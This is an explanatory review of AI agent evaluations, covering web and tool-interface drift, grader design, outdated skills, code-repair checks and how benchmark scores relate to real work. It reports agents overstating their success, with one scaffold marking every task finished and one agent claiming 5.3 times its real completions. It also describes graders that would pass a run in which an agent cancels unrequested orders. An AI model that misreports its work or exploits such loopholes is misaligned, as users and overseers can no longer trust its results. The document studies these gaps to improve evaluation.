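
The release compares what agents report with what can be confirmed from the log. It covers 24 combinations of model and scaffold, with one run of each. The table shows four of these combinations.

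| Model | Scaffold | Reported as finished | Confirmed by the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenManus had the largest difference, 41 points. With OpenHands, the same model's reports almost matched the log. OpenManus reported every task as finished for three of the four models tested with it, so those reports can't be used to tell which tasks succeeded. Gemini with OpenHands didn't report 18 of its 87 confirmed successes as finished. Depending on the scaffold, a user who relied on these reports would therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the agent succeeded.

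### Disturbances under control

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on ten generated websites, including a shop, an email service and a calendar. It ran 149 tasks in the original environment and again under each of six disturbances. Scripts verified several checkpoints in each task, such as reaching the right page or filling in the right fields. The table gives the share of checkpoints that agents passed, not the share of tasks they completed. The average covers all eight models in the study.

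| Condition | Average | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 54% | 55.5% | 55.0% | 59.3% |
| Misleading or redundant page code | 50% | 49.6% | 51.5% | 55.2% |
| Rotated, resized or shifted elements | 46% | 49.1% | 41.6% | 53.7% |
| Actions that fail at random | 46% | 45.5% | 47.7% | 51.3% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% | 39.8% | 42.3% | 49.0% |
| Double-click required, with a notice | 31% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 39.4% |
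| Double-click required, without a notice | 26% | 23.4% | 28.9% | 28.9% |

Agents handled untidy pages fairly well but did badly when the rule for clicking changed. In one condition, a single click only selected some elements, and the agent had to discover that it needed to double-click. Agents repeated an action back to back in more than 96 percent of runs under the two double-click conditions, compared with 58 percent on the original sites. In one run, the agent repeated the same action 92 times.

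GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on the original sites. Claude led by 10 points when the page displayed a notice about double-clicking, but GPT-5.2 did better on distorted layouts. Scores on the original sites would not have predicted either difference.

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition. They needed 7.0 steps on average on the original sites and 7.7 when they had to discover the double-click rule. The agents averaged 49 to 80 steps on the original sites and had a limit of 100, so they had much less room to recover from problems.

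That limit may explain some of the losses. In the condition with random failures, each affected action failed 35 percent of the time. An agent that repeated each failed action until it worked would need about 1.5 times as many steps. The number of steps people took rose by about the same factor, from 7.0 to 10.3. An agent that normally takes 70 steps would need more than 100. A higher limit would show whether agents can't recover from failed actions or just run out of steps.

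Agents also overestimated their success, in the worst case reporting 5.3 times as many successful tasks as they had completed. This ratio can rise even if the number of reported successes stays the same. For example, an agent that reports 40 successes has a ratio of 2 if it completed 20 tasks and 5 if it completed 8. The ratio therefore shows only that agents' reports of success didn't fall in proportion to their performance, not that the disturbances made them more confident.

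### Results for newer models

*LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks in several languages, includes more recent models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest success rate on undisturbed text tasks, near 80 percent in each language, but its rate fell below 20 percent after the researchers introduced interface disruptions. GPT-6 Luna's rate fell less, which moved it into first place. *RealGUINoise* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each desktop or web task. Interface noise reduced the share of tasks they solved at least once by 13.8 to 42.9 percent of its original value. Agents with identical scores on clean interfaces had very different scores on noisy ones, and noise also made every agent behave less safely.

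Some changes matter much less. *SCAFFOLD* shuffled page attributes that have no visible function, such as the internal names of buttons, each time a WebArena page loaded. The paper's own agent lost 2.1 points and two others lost 3.6 to 4.4. An agent can ignore a new internal name if it finds the search box by its purpose rather than by a stored name. The difference between the agents is small, though, and comes from a paper promoting one of them.

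There is little evidence on how frontier models handle interface changes. TimeWarp reports no scores by version for any of them and uses GPT-5 only as the teacher. GPT-5 completed 757 of 768 training tasks with plans that people had refined, and 60 to 70 percent of a subset with unrefined plans. But it also received the expected answers, so these figures don't measure how well it would cope with a redesign unaided. StressWeb tests GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest models in late 2025, but its disturbances are not redesigns. The newer models in LoWAgent and WebPageBench are mostly smaller or cheaper, and WebPageBench doesn't separate results by interface.

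The small models' results probably don't transfer directly to stronger models. A stronger model may recover from a missing button by trying another route, but it can also lose more points because it starts with a higher score. Testing a current flagship model on all six TimeWarp versions would answer much of the question of how stronger models fare, and it would require no new websites.

### Will future redesigns resemble past ones?

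Ishmam and Marino reconstructed TimeWarp's old designs using coding agents and archived pages, but the archive had gaps. They had no individual article pages for the 2001 version of Wikipedia, so they extrapolated from the front page. When they measured the finished sites, features such as mobile layouts appeared at about the right time. Since they built each version to match its period, this confirms that they got the broad history right, but it doesn't confirm the small details that might confuse an agent.

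The range of sites is also narrow. TimeWarp doesn't include social media, shared documents, streaming services or government websites. The versions of its encyclopedia are fairly similar, averaging between 329 and 398 interactive elements per page, so they are a weaker test of large redesigns than the versions of its shop. StressWeb has ten sites, but one automated process generated all of them, and the disturbances were applied one at a time.

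A larger uncertainty is whether an old design is a good substitute for a new one. Models have probably seen many pages like version 5 in training and fewer like version 1, so a low score on version 1 may reflect unfamiliarity with old websites. A future design would also be unfamiliar, but in other ways. Most updates are much smaller than a jump between decades, and some may be meant to help agents or keep them out. If sites let agents call tools directly, changes to those tools could matter more than changes to a button's position.

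The loss a user should expect also depends on how often a disturbance occurs. Pop-ups lowered the average checkpoint rate in StressWeb by about 11 points when they appeared in every run. If similar pop-ups appeared on one visit in five, the average loss would be about 2 points. But a rare change could still be serious. If a company's main supplier redesigned its ordering page, every later order from that supplier would use the new page.

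Testing agents on a site's interface from before and after a real redesign would provide better evidence. A researcher could record both versions, rebuild them on the same data, and test agents whose training ended before the new design appeared. Collecting enough pairs would take years for major redesigns but perhaps months for smaller updates. The collection should include both routine and dramatic changes, so that the average drop in performance reflects what agents are likely to encounter.

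## How do agents fare when tools and code interfaces change?

Agents that call tools depend on tool names, descriptions and lists, which developers change just as they change web pages. In one experiment, such changes lowered a small model's accuracy from 76 to 71 percent, and adding a single tool caused most of the drop. On a benchmark with six versions of a large tool catalogue, the best agent completed 42 percent of the tasks, but this score is weak evidence of how well it copes with change.

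### What a tool interface consists of

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) divides a tool interface into three parts: the tool's description, its schema (the names and types of its arguments) and the list of tools the model can choose from. The model receives all three as text. Interface drift changes this text but not what the tool does.

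In the mock shop, an agent might change the address by calling `change_address(order_id=1047, address="18 Mill Lane")`. Suppose the shop's developers then make three changes.

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Changes the delivery address of an open order" | The same, with an outdated example that still uses `order_id` |
| Schema | `order_id`, `address` | `order_ref`, `address` |
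| Available tools | `change_address` | `change_address` and `save_address`, which adds an address to the customer's address book |

The correct call is now `change_address(order_ref=1047, address="18 Mill Lane")`. An agent that copies the outdated example gets an error, because `order_ref` is missing. An agent that picks the distractor, `save_address`, gets no error, but the parcel still goes to the old address.

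Renaming an argument tests only one of the abilities an agent needs when tools change. The table separates three of them because an agent can be good at one and bad at another.

| Ability | Change in the mock shop | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of surface change | `order_id` becomes `order_ref` | Success on the same tasks before and after |
| Recovery from a broken workflow | `change_address` disappears and two new tools replace it | Success on tasks whose usual route no longer works |
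| Discovery of a better route | One new tool does the work of three, which all still work | How often the agent uses the new tool |

An ordinary success rate can't reveal a failure of discovery, since an agent that never notices the new tool still passes.

### Small changes and one extra tool

Chattopadhyay and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They used 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, where the details for a tool call are scattered through a conversation between several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). On DICE-BENCH they also applied each kind of change separately.

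| Change | Original tools | Changed tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 76.0% | 74.7% | −1.3 points |
| Schemas only | 76.7% | 76.0% | −0.7 points |
| One distractor tool only | 75.7% | 71.0% | −4.7 points |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | −5.0 points |

The model's score on the same original tasks varied by one point across the four runs. The losses from new descriptions and schemas are about that size, so they could be due to chance. With the distractor, the model solved 14 fewer tasks out of 300, nearly as large a drop as with all the changes together.

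However, each of these tasks originally came with exactly one tool. Adding the distractor therefore made the model choose between tools, which may affect its performance more than adding a tool to a list of fifty would. The model also seems to have rarely completed a call to the wrong tool. In the main DICE-BENCH run, it failed 22 tasks that it had solved with the original tools. Twenty of these failures were invalid or incomplete calls, and the other two had wrong argument values.

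On BFCL, the researchers made heavier changes, including three distractors for each task, and accuracy after drift was 58.0 percent. The model failed 84 tasks, 45 of which it had solved with the original tools. It failed the other 39 both times, so its original score was at most 80.5 percent and the changes lowered it by at most 22.5 points. GPT-4o-mini, an older commercial model, fell only from 86.5 to 84.0 percent. Stronger models may tolerate such changes better, but one model's loss of five tasks is weak evidence.

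Strict scoring adds more uncertainty. A Mistral model scored higher on the changed DICE-BENCH tools (77.7 percent) than on the originals (74.0 percent). The researchers inspected the 23 tasks it had apparently gained and found that 15 were due to formatting differences, such as how the model wrote a text value. A grader that rejects harmless formatting can therefore produce a false gain almost as large as the loss measured for Qwen.

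The researchers designed the changes themselves, then compared them with 11 entries from the official changelogs of Notion and Stripe, two companies that offer services other software can call. Six entries matched the study's documentation or schema changes, and three resembled its added tools. The other two were larger redesigns, which the study doesn't cover. Eleven entries from two companies are enough to show that such changes happen, but not how often. In this sample, the most common changes were the kinds that hurt performance least on DICE-BENCH.

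### Checking a call before it runs

The same study tested a repair method that needs no retraining. A program checks whether the model's call names an available tool, includes every required argument and has the right structure. If the call fails any of these checks, the model gets the errors, its own invalid call and a short standard description of the tool, and tries once more. If the call names no tool, the model first has to choose one from the list.

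A second attempt might help even without this information, so the researchers also ran two controls. In one, they gave the model the same prompt again. In the other, they told it that its call was invalid and listed the names of the available tools.

| Benchmark | After drift | Same prompt again | Told of error, with tool names | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-BENCH | 71.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% | 81.3% |
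| BFCL | 59.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

The specific error messages therefore matter far more than the second attempt. In the mock shop, the message "`order_ref` is missing" is almost a complete correction. But the check would accept a well-formed call to `save_address`, because it doesn't compare the call with the customer's request.

On DICE-BENCH, the repaired score is higher than the original 76.3 percent because the method also fixes mistakes unrelated to drift. Those fixes account for 10 of the 29 tasks it gained in the main run, so the gain from repair overstates the damage from drift. Repair also used 33 percent more tokens on DICE-BENCH and 47 percent more on BFCL.

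The benefit of repair varied between models. On BFCL, repair raised a larger Qwen model's score from 63.5 to 84.5 percent, but Llama 4 Scout's only from 63.5 to 66.5, because Llama often failed to name any tool even when asked again. GPT-4o-mini had little lost accuracy to recover. The strong results all come from one model family, so developers using another would have to repeat the test.

### Six versions of a tool catalogue

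Real services also split, merge and retire tools. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, such as artist bookings and farm equipment, and reserves 397 for testing. An agent talks to a simulated user and uses tools to read and change a database. The tasks stay the same across six versions of the tool catalogue, unlike in ProEvolve, where each version has its own tasks.

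Each version has between 799 and 892 tools. From one version to the next, 110 to 196 tools appear and 120 to 200 disappear. A language model proposes each change, which can rename a tool, split it into several or merge several into one. The old tools may or may not remain available. Tests then check that the replacement has the same relevant effects, and the generator rejects any new version that makes an original capability unreachable. The generator can also make tool descriptions incomplete or outdated.

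Because these changes preserve what agents can do, every task should remain solvable, but the shortest route may change. Qiao and colleagues find it by dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by combining the best solutions to shorter ones. They start from the ordered list of functions in the task's original solution. Let best(i) be the fewest calls needed to cover the first i functions, with best(0) = 0. Then

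best(i) = min over j < i of [best(j) + cost(j + 1, i)],

where cost(j + 1, i) is the fewest calls with which the current tools can replace functions j + 1 to i as a block.

Suppose changing an address originally took three calls: `find_order`, `check_status` and `change_address`. A new version adds `open_order`, which combines the first two, and replaces `change_address` with `draft_change` and `confirm_change`. The first function still takes one call, so best(1) = 1. `open_order` covers the first two functions in one call, so best(2) = 1. The last function now takes two calls, so best(3) = 1 + 2 = 3. An agent that ignores `open_order` needs four calls.

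A program replays every reference route to confirm that it works. Each route is the shortest that keeps the original order and uses only the replacements available to the generator, so an agent could sometimes find a shorter one. Qiao and colleagues also calculate the cheapest route, using a language model's estimate of each call's cost.

### Is change the reason for the low scores?

GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold had the highest success rate, 42.3 percent, just ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash with 41.7 percent. Without Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 31.7 percent, 10.6 points lower. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 30.0 percent.

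These are averages over the six versions, and they don't show that change caused the failures. The catalogue stays fixed during each run, so a model that keeps no notes from earlier runs has no change to adapt to, only one large set of tools to work with. Its results show how well it can find and use tools in such a catalogue.

Finding the right tools is hard. GPT-5.5 in Codex retrieved 90 percent of the tools on the reference routes, but only 20 percent of the tools it retrieved were on those routes. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose as Qiao and colleagues narrowed its selection of tools to only the relevant ones, but also giving it the reference route didn't help further. It still made mistakes in using the tools, even when it knew which ones to call and in what order.

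Change can hurt an agent that carries something over from earlier versions, such as a library of skills (written procedures based on past runs). Qiao and colleagues compared four methods for learning skills with DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. All four raised success on version 1, but AutoSkill fell below the plain model on versions 3 and 5. The other three didn't show this reversal in success rate, so the results don't support a general claim that old experience becomes harmful.

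A more controlled experiment started each model with the same skill library on version 1 and varied only what happened to the library afterwards. The table shows average success on the later versions.

| Skill library after version 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Rebuilt for each version | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Updated where needed | 36.8% | 40.8% |

DeepSeek scored 2.9 points lower with an unchanged skill library than with a selectively updated one. GPT-5.5 scored 1.2 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Outdated skills therefore did limited harm here. GPT-5.5 even scored higher with the outdated library than with no skills, although the software that supplied the skills also helped it search for tools.

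Stronger evidence would come from testing two agents on the same tasks in every version, one with a frozen library and one with no library. If change causes the failures, the frozen library's advantage should shrink as the catalogue differs more from version 1.

### Would the grader notice a harmful change?

A run on Δτ-Bench passes if the agent makes all the required changes to the database, even if it makes other changes too. In the mock shop, an agent asked to change the address on order 1047 could also cancel the customer's other two orders and still pass.

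The rest of the evaluation wouldn't reliably catch this. For each successful run, the efficiency score is the length of the reference route divided by the number of calls the agent made, capped at 1. If the reference route has three calls, a fourth call that cancels an order would lower the score to 0.75, but so would a harmless extra lookup. The tools enforce the service's rules and would block some harmful actions, but not this one, because cancelling an order is normally allowed. The simulated user sees only the messages and doesn't grade the run.

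Qiao and colleagues describe no other check that would fail such a run, and they don't report how many passing runs contained unwanted changes. The published success rates may therefore be too high for anyone who needs an agent to leave other records alone. A grader could allow the extra changes that a replacement tool makes by design, such as a log entry, and fail the run for any others.

Another gap in the rule is that every run passes when a task only requires looking something up, because G is then empty. This is much as an agent that does nothing passes some of τ-bench's airline tasks. Such tasks make up at most about 27 percent of the test set, because the weakest model passed only that share.

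### Credit for recovery and discovery

Qiao and colleagues report separate scores for tasks whose reference route has just become longer and tasks whose reference route has just become shorter. The first is meant to measure how well agents adapt to broken workflows, and the second how well they discover improvements. Both are averages of the efficiency score, with failed runs counted as zero.

Neither score measures only the ability it is named for. Suppose a new tool shortens a route from four calls to three. An agent that doesn't discover the tool and makes the old four calls still gets 0.75, while an agent that finds it but mistypes the address gets 0. An evaluator could measure discovery by counting how often the agent uses the new route on tasks where both routes work.

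The adaptation score has a similar problem, because an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the extra calls it now requires. On version 3, AutoSkill and another skill method, EvoSkill, scored 0 on tasks that now needed more calls, while the plain model scored 11.1 percent. One perfect run out of nine would give 11.1 percent, so how far these scores can be trusted depends on how many tasks were affected. It would also help to compare each agent's score with its score on the same tasks one version earlier.

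STEWARD, the software that Qiao and colleagues built to update skills and supply tools together, beat the best earlier method by an average of 5.3 points on adaptation and 4.0 on discovery when routes were measured by calls. It also raised overall success from 36.4 to 39.0 percent, which may explain some of the gains in adaptation and discovery.

### When a tool doesn't work as documented

A tool malfunction can also block an agent's usual way of completing a task. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Function Calling* with ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks whose tools contain deliberate faults. Each task can still be solved, for example by retrying, using another tool or comparing sources. The table gives the average success rate of the 12 models they tested.

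| Fault | Example in the mock shop | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Output in an unexpected form | The order total includes a currency sign | 58% |
| Outdated documentation | The tool expects `order_ref`, but its description says `order_id` | 42% |
| Failed execution | The order lookup times out | 33% |
| Conflicting sources | Two tools return different addresses | 32% |
| Damaged call | Intermediate software drops the order number | 26% |

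The faults don't all affect the same tasks, so these differences may partly reflect task difficulty. Outdated documentation is also a more serious problem here than in the function-calling study, because the model has to infer the current argument names from the tool's behaviour instead of reading them in the schema.

The best model on ToolBench-X, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 percent of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3 percent. Tian and colleagues also ran five models on 200 of the tasks with and without the tool faults. Success rates were about 35 to 50 percentage points higher without the faults. This comparison is better evidence of the effect of unreliable tools than a low score alone.

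They then gave the models help after each failure. Ten more rounds of interaction raised success rates by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a brief explanation of the fault raised them by 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 52 percent with the extra rounds and 84 percent with the explanation. The models could often recover once told what was wrong, so diagnosing the fault was a larger problem than recovering from it. In real use, there may be nobody to tell an agent that it has failed or explain why.

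### Outdated skills

A written skill that is correct when an agent stores it can later become wrong. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftBench, which tests whether software can find such skills. It contains 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change. In 281 pairs, the change makes part of the skill outdated, and 107 of these changes come from real package registries and changelogs. In the other 599, nothing relevant has changed.

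Not every outdated detail in a skill matters. If the mock shop moves its address service from version 2 to version 3, that may break a skill that tells the agent to send requests to version 2, but it won't break one that mentions version 2 only in a comment about the shop's history. SkillGuard, the researchers' tool, identifies the details a skill relies on and checks only those. It raised no false alarms on the 599 unaffected pairs. It found 76 percent of the known changes with the best of five language models, but only 24 percent with the worst.

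Fan and colleagues also examined 49 real skills and confirmed that 22 contained something outdated. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills. By labels fixed in advance, 12 of those flags were correct, and SkillGuard missed 10 outdated skills. A later review found that the other two flags were also correct.

A language model successfully repaired outdated skills 10 percent of the time when told only that the skill was outdated, and 78 percent of the time when also given SkillGuard's account of the failed assumption. The first figure is low partly because a repair counts only if it removes the old value and includes the required new one, which a model can't easily supply without being given it. With a plain description of the change, the model succeeded 60 percent of the time, which isn't significantly different from 78 percent in this sample.

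These tests show that outdated skills are common in this collection and that software can find many of them. They don't show how many tasks would fail, because no agent carried out the skills. An agent might notice an error and work around it, as some did on ToolBench-X, or follow the old instruction without getting an error.

### Code repairs that pass the check

Software updates can also cause silent errors of this kind. For instance, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` may now print `3` without crashing. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a check before release would accept a wrong repair. It uses 73 repair tasks based on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite.

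In the main experiment, each repair combined code fragments from a fixed set, so the researchers could run every possible repair. A check that used only typical inputs accepted 41.0 percent of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge case, an unusual input based on the release notes, reduced this to 6.5 percent. Both checks rejected 1 percent of correct repairs.

If an update to the mock shop's software dropped leading zeros from postcodes, a repair tested only on 90210 could pass while still turning 02139 into 2139. The change would be in the release notes, so a tester who read them would know to try a postcode that starts with zero.

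The researchers wrote the edge cases themselves and required each one to expose the fault in the unrepaired program, so these cases are better than those a typical tester would write. But inputs written by GPT-5.6 Luna, which saw the release notes and the requirements but not the program, worked almost as well. With up to three of these inputs, the check accepted 7.0 percent of wrong repairs. The figure rose to 9.0 percent when inputs that happened to match hidden tests were excluded.

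These percentages cover every wrong repair on the menu, whether or not models tend to choose it. Four models therefore also chose repairs, each making 456 attempts per condition. The table shows how many attempts ended with the check accepting a wrong repair.

| Model | Typical inputs | With an edge case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49 | 7 |

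The models also saw the edge case and could revise a repair that failed it, so some of the improvement comes from better repairs, not only from a stricter check.

Chen and colleagues then had three models write whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on typical inputs, adding the edge case reduced the share accepted from 52 to 11 percent for gpt-oss-20b, from 65 to 11 percent for Qwen3.6, and only from 71 to 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are uncertain. They still suggest that a check that catches most of a weaker model's errors may miss half of a stronger model's, which is a reason to test a check on the mistakes of the model that will use it.

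## Do benchmark results carry over to real work?

Agents that do well on benchmarks often complete much less work to the standards of the people who would use it. Maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, a figure adjusted for how often they also reject human work. An agent that scores 83.5 percent on short desktop tasks completed 20.6 percent of tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. Yet developers at one software company produced roughly twice as many code changes while adopting AI tools, a gain that tests of agents working alone can't measure.

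### Would maintainers accept the code?

Researchers can collect criterion evidence for SWE-bench Verified by checking whether a project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the code, would accept an agent's patch. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches as pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before merging them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

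METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which patches came from people. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of issues, while the maintainers would have merged about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment.

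The adjustment is based on few patches. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 68 percent baseline is about 54 to 80 percent, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54 percent and about 29 points with a baseline of 80 percent. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

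Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for most rejections: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many of the functional faults, but not most of the poor code. Strict reviewing doesn't fully explain the rejections. METR also counted every patch that maintainers rated at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85 percent of the human patches met, and the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

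The choice of criterion may also change how models rank. METR estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time. GPT-5 came second when the tests were the criterion, with 39 minutes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50. It fell to 2 minutes when the maintainers' decisions were the criterion, level with the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Sonnet 4.5 fell to 8. These estimates are unstable because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, but METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

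### Good engineering, rejected research

A benchmark can also cover only the part of a job that is easy to score. Most tests of AI research ask an agent to improve a fixed number, such as a model's accuracy after training. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

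Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credit and full access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, debugged crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Apart from setup, people stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

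These agents would probably have scored high on a test of the engineering alone. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so OpenClaw is unlikely to be the main cause.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and no human researcher attempted the questions under the same limits. The graders were co-authors of the study, had their own answers to the same questions, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Conference reviewing is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 are so far from acceptance that noise or moderate bias probably didn't decide the outcome.

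### More code, fewer extra releases

Field studies measure what happens when people use AI in their jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. It also tracked new apps in four marketplaces.

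| Study | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 times |
| | The same, main estimate of AI's contribution | 1.46 times |
| | Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 2.8 times |
| | Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| | Releases | 1.3 times |
| | Total use of new apps in their first three months | No increase |

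He and colleagues prefer a figure of 1.46 to the company's raw 2.09, which includes changes that affected everyone. The lower figure comes from comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months. It is still uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so most other companies should expect less.

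The number of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the work. At the same company, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent as automated review replaced some human review. The share that reversed earlier changes stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss slower problems such as hard-to-maintain code.

On GitHub, the gains shrink at each step from writing code to releasing software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to steps that still depend on people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified version of one step, with equal weights, is

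Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code that arrives, H is the human effort at that step and Y is what comes out. If all three start at 1, tripling X raises Y by 24 percent, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent. A much better coding agent might therefore barely change the number of releases until review speeds up too.

### Why field studies don't validate a benchmark

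Neither study shows whether a higher benchmark score predicts better results at work. Testing that would require several agents with known scores and a measure of what people achieved with each. The company's records don't show which model a developer used. When He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three model releases, they found as large an effect for an invented release date as for the real ones. Demirer and colleagues compare types of tool, such as autocomplete and autonomous agents, rather than models with different scores.

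The field studies also measure people and AI together. If output rises by half, the agent may have written good code, or the developers may have become skilled at correcting bad code. A company could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning developers to agents with different benchmark scores, then checking months later how many of their code changes still worked and how long the developers had spent on them.

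A merged pull request is also weaker evidence of good code in the field than acceptance was in METR's study. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. An agent could have a high merge rate in such projects because nobody checked its code closely.

### How use differs from a test

Even a perfectly graded benchmark usually leaves out conditions that matter at work.

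| Difference | In the mock shop | In a real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests | "Change the address on order 1047" | "Can you send the big one to my office?" |
| Long tasks | One address change | A day of returns, refunds and stock checks |
| Shared state | A fresh database for each run | A colleague edits the same order |
| Human help | None | Staff answer questions and correct mistakes |
| Costly errors | Every failure costs one point | A valuable parcel goes to a stranger |
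| Changing goals | The instruction stays the same | The customer cancels halfway through |

Even benchmarks built from real work differ from it in some of these ways. OpenAI points out that the issues used in coding benchmarks come from projects where contributors and maintainers often discuss a problem at length. An agent that sees only the issue text has to guess what the discussion would have settled.

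A success rate also doesn't show how much failures cost. Suppose agent A fails 10 of 100 address changes, and each time it stops and reports the problem, which costs the shop £1. Agent B fails 5, but each failure sends a parcel to the wrong place and costs £50. Agent B's failures cost £250 in total, compared with £10 for agent A's, even though agent B has the higher score.

### Longer tasks and partial credit

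*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) includes several of these conditions in a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the agent must ask a simulated user about an inconsistency in the records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld.

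The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A task is fully complete only if it passes all of them, while the partial score gives credit for each part done. The table shows three agents that could take several actions per step.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
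| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 get almost the same partial credit, but Opus 4.7 completes more tasks. With 108 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.8's completion rate is about 14 to 29 percent, so the ranking is uncertain. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) later reported that its largest model fully completed 21.2 percent of tasks and had a partial score of 53.3 percent, about the same as Opus 4.8.

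An agent can earn a high partial score but complete few tasks, because missing even one checkpoint leaves a task incomplete. If an agent met each of 27 checkpoints independently 95 percent of the time, it would complete only 25 percent of tasks. To complete half, it would need to meet each checkpoint 97.5 percent of the time. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task tends to miss many at once. Opus 4.8, for example, averaged a partial score of about 43 percent on the tasks it didn't complete.

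Which score is more useful depends on who gets the unfinished work. A half-finished video edit may save an editor an hour. But an expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong amount may be worse than no claim, because somebody has to find the error and withdraw it.

The length of the tasks explains only part of their difficulty. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes. But even on tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent, far below the 79 to 83 percent that the leading agents score on the original OSWorld. Agents often forgot constraints, missed new information or guessed when they should have asked the user.

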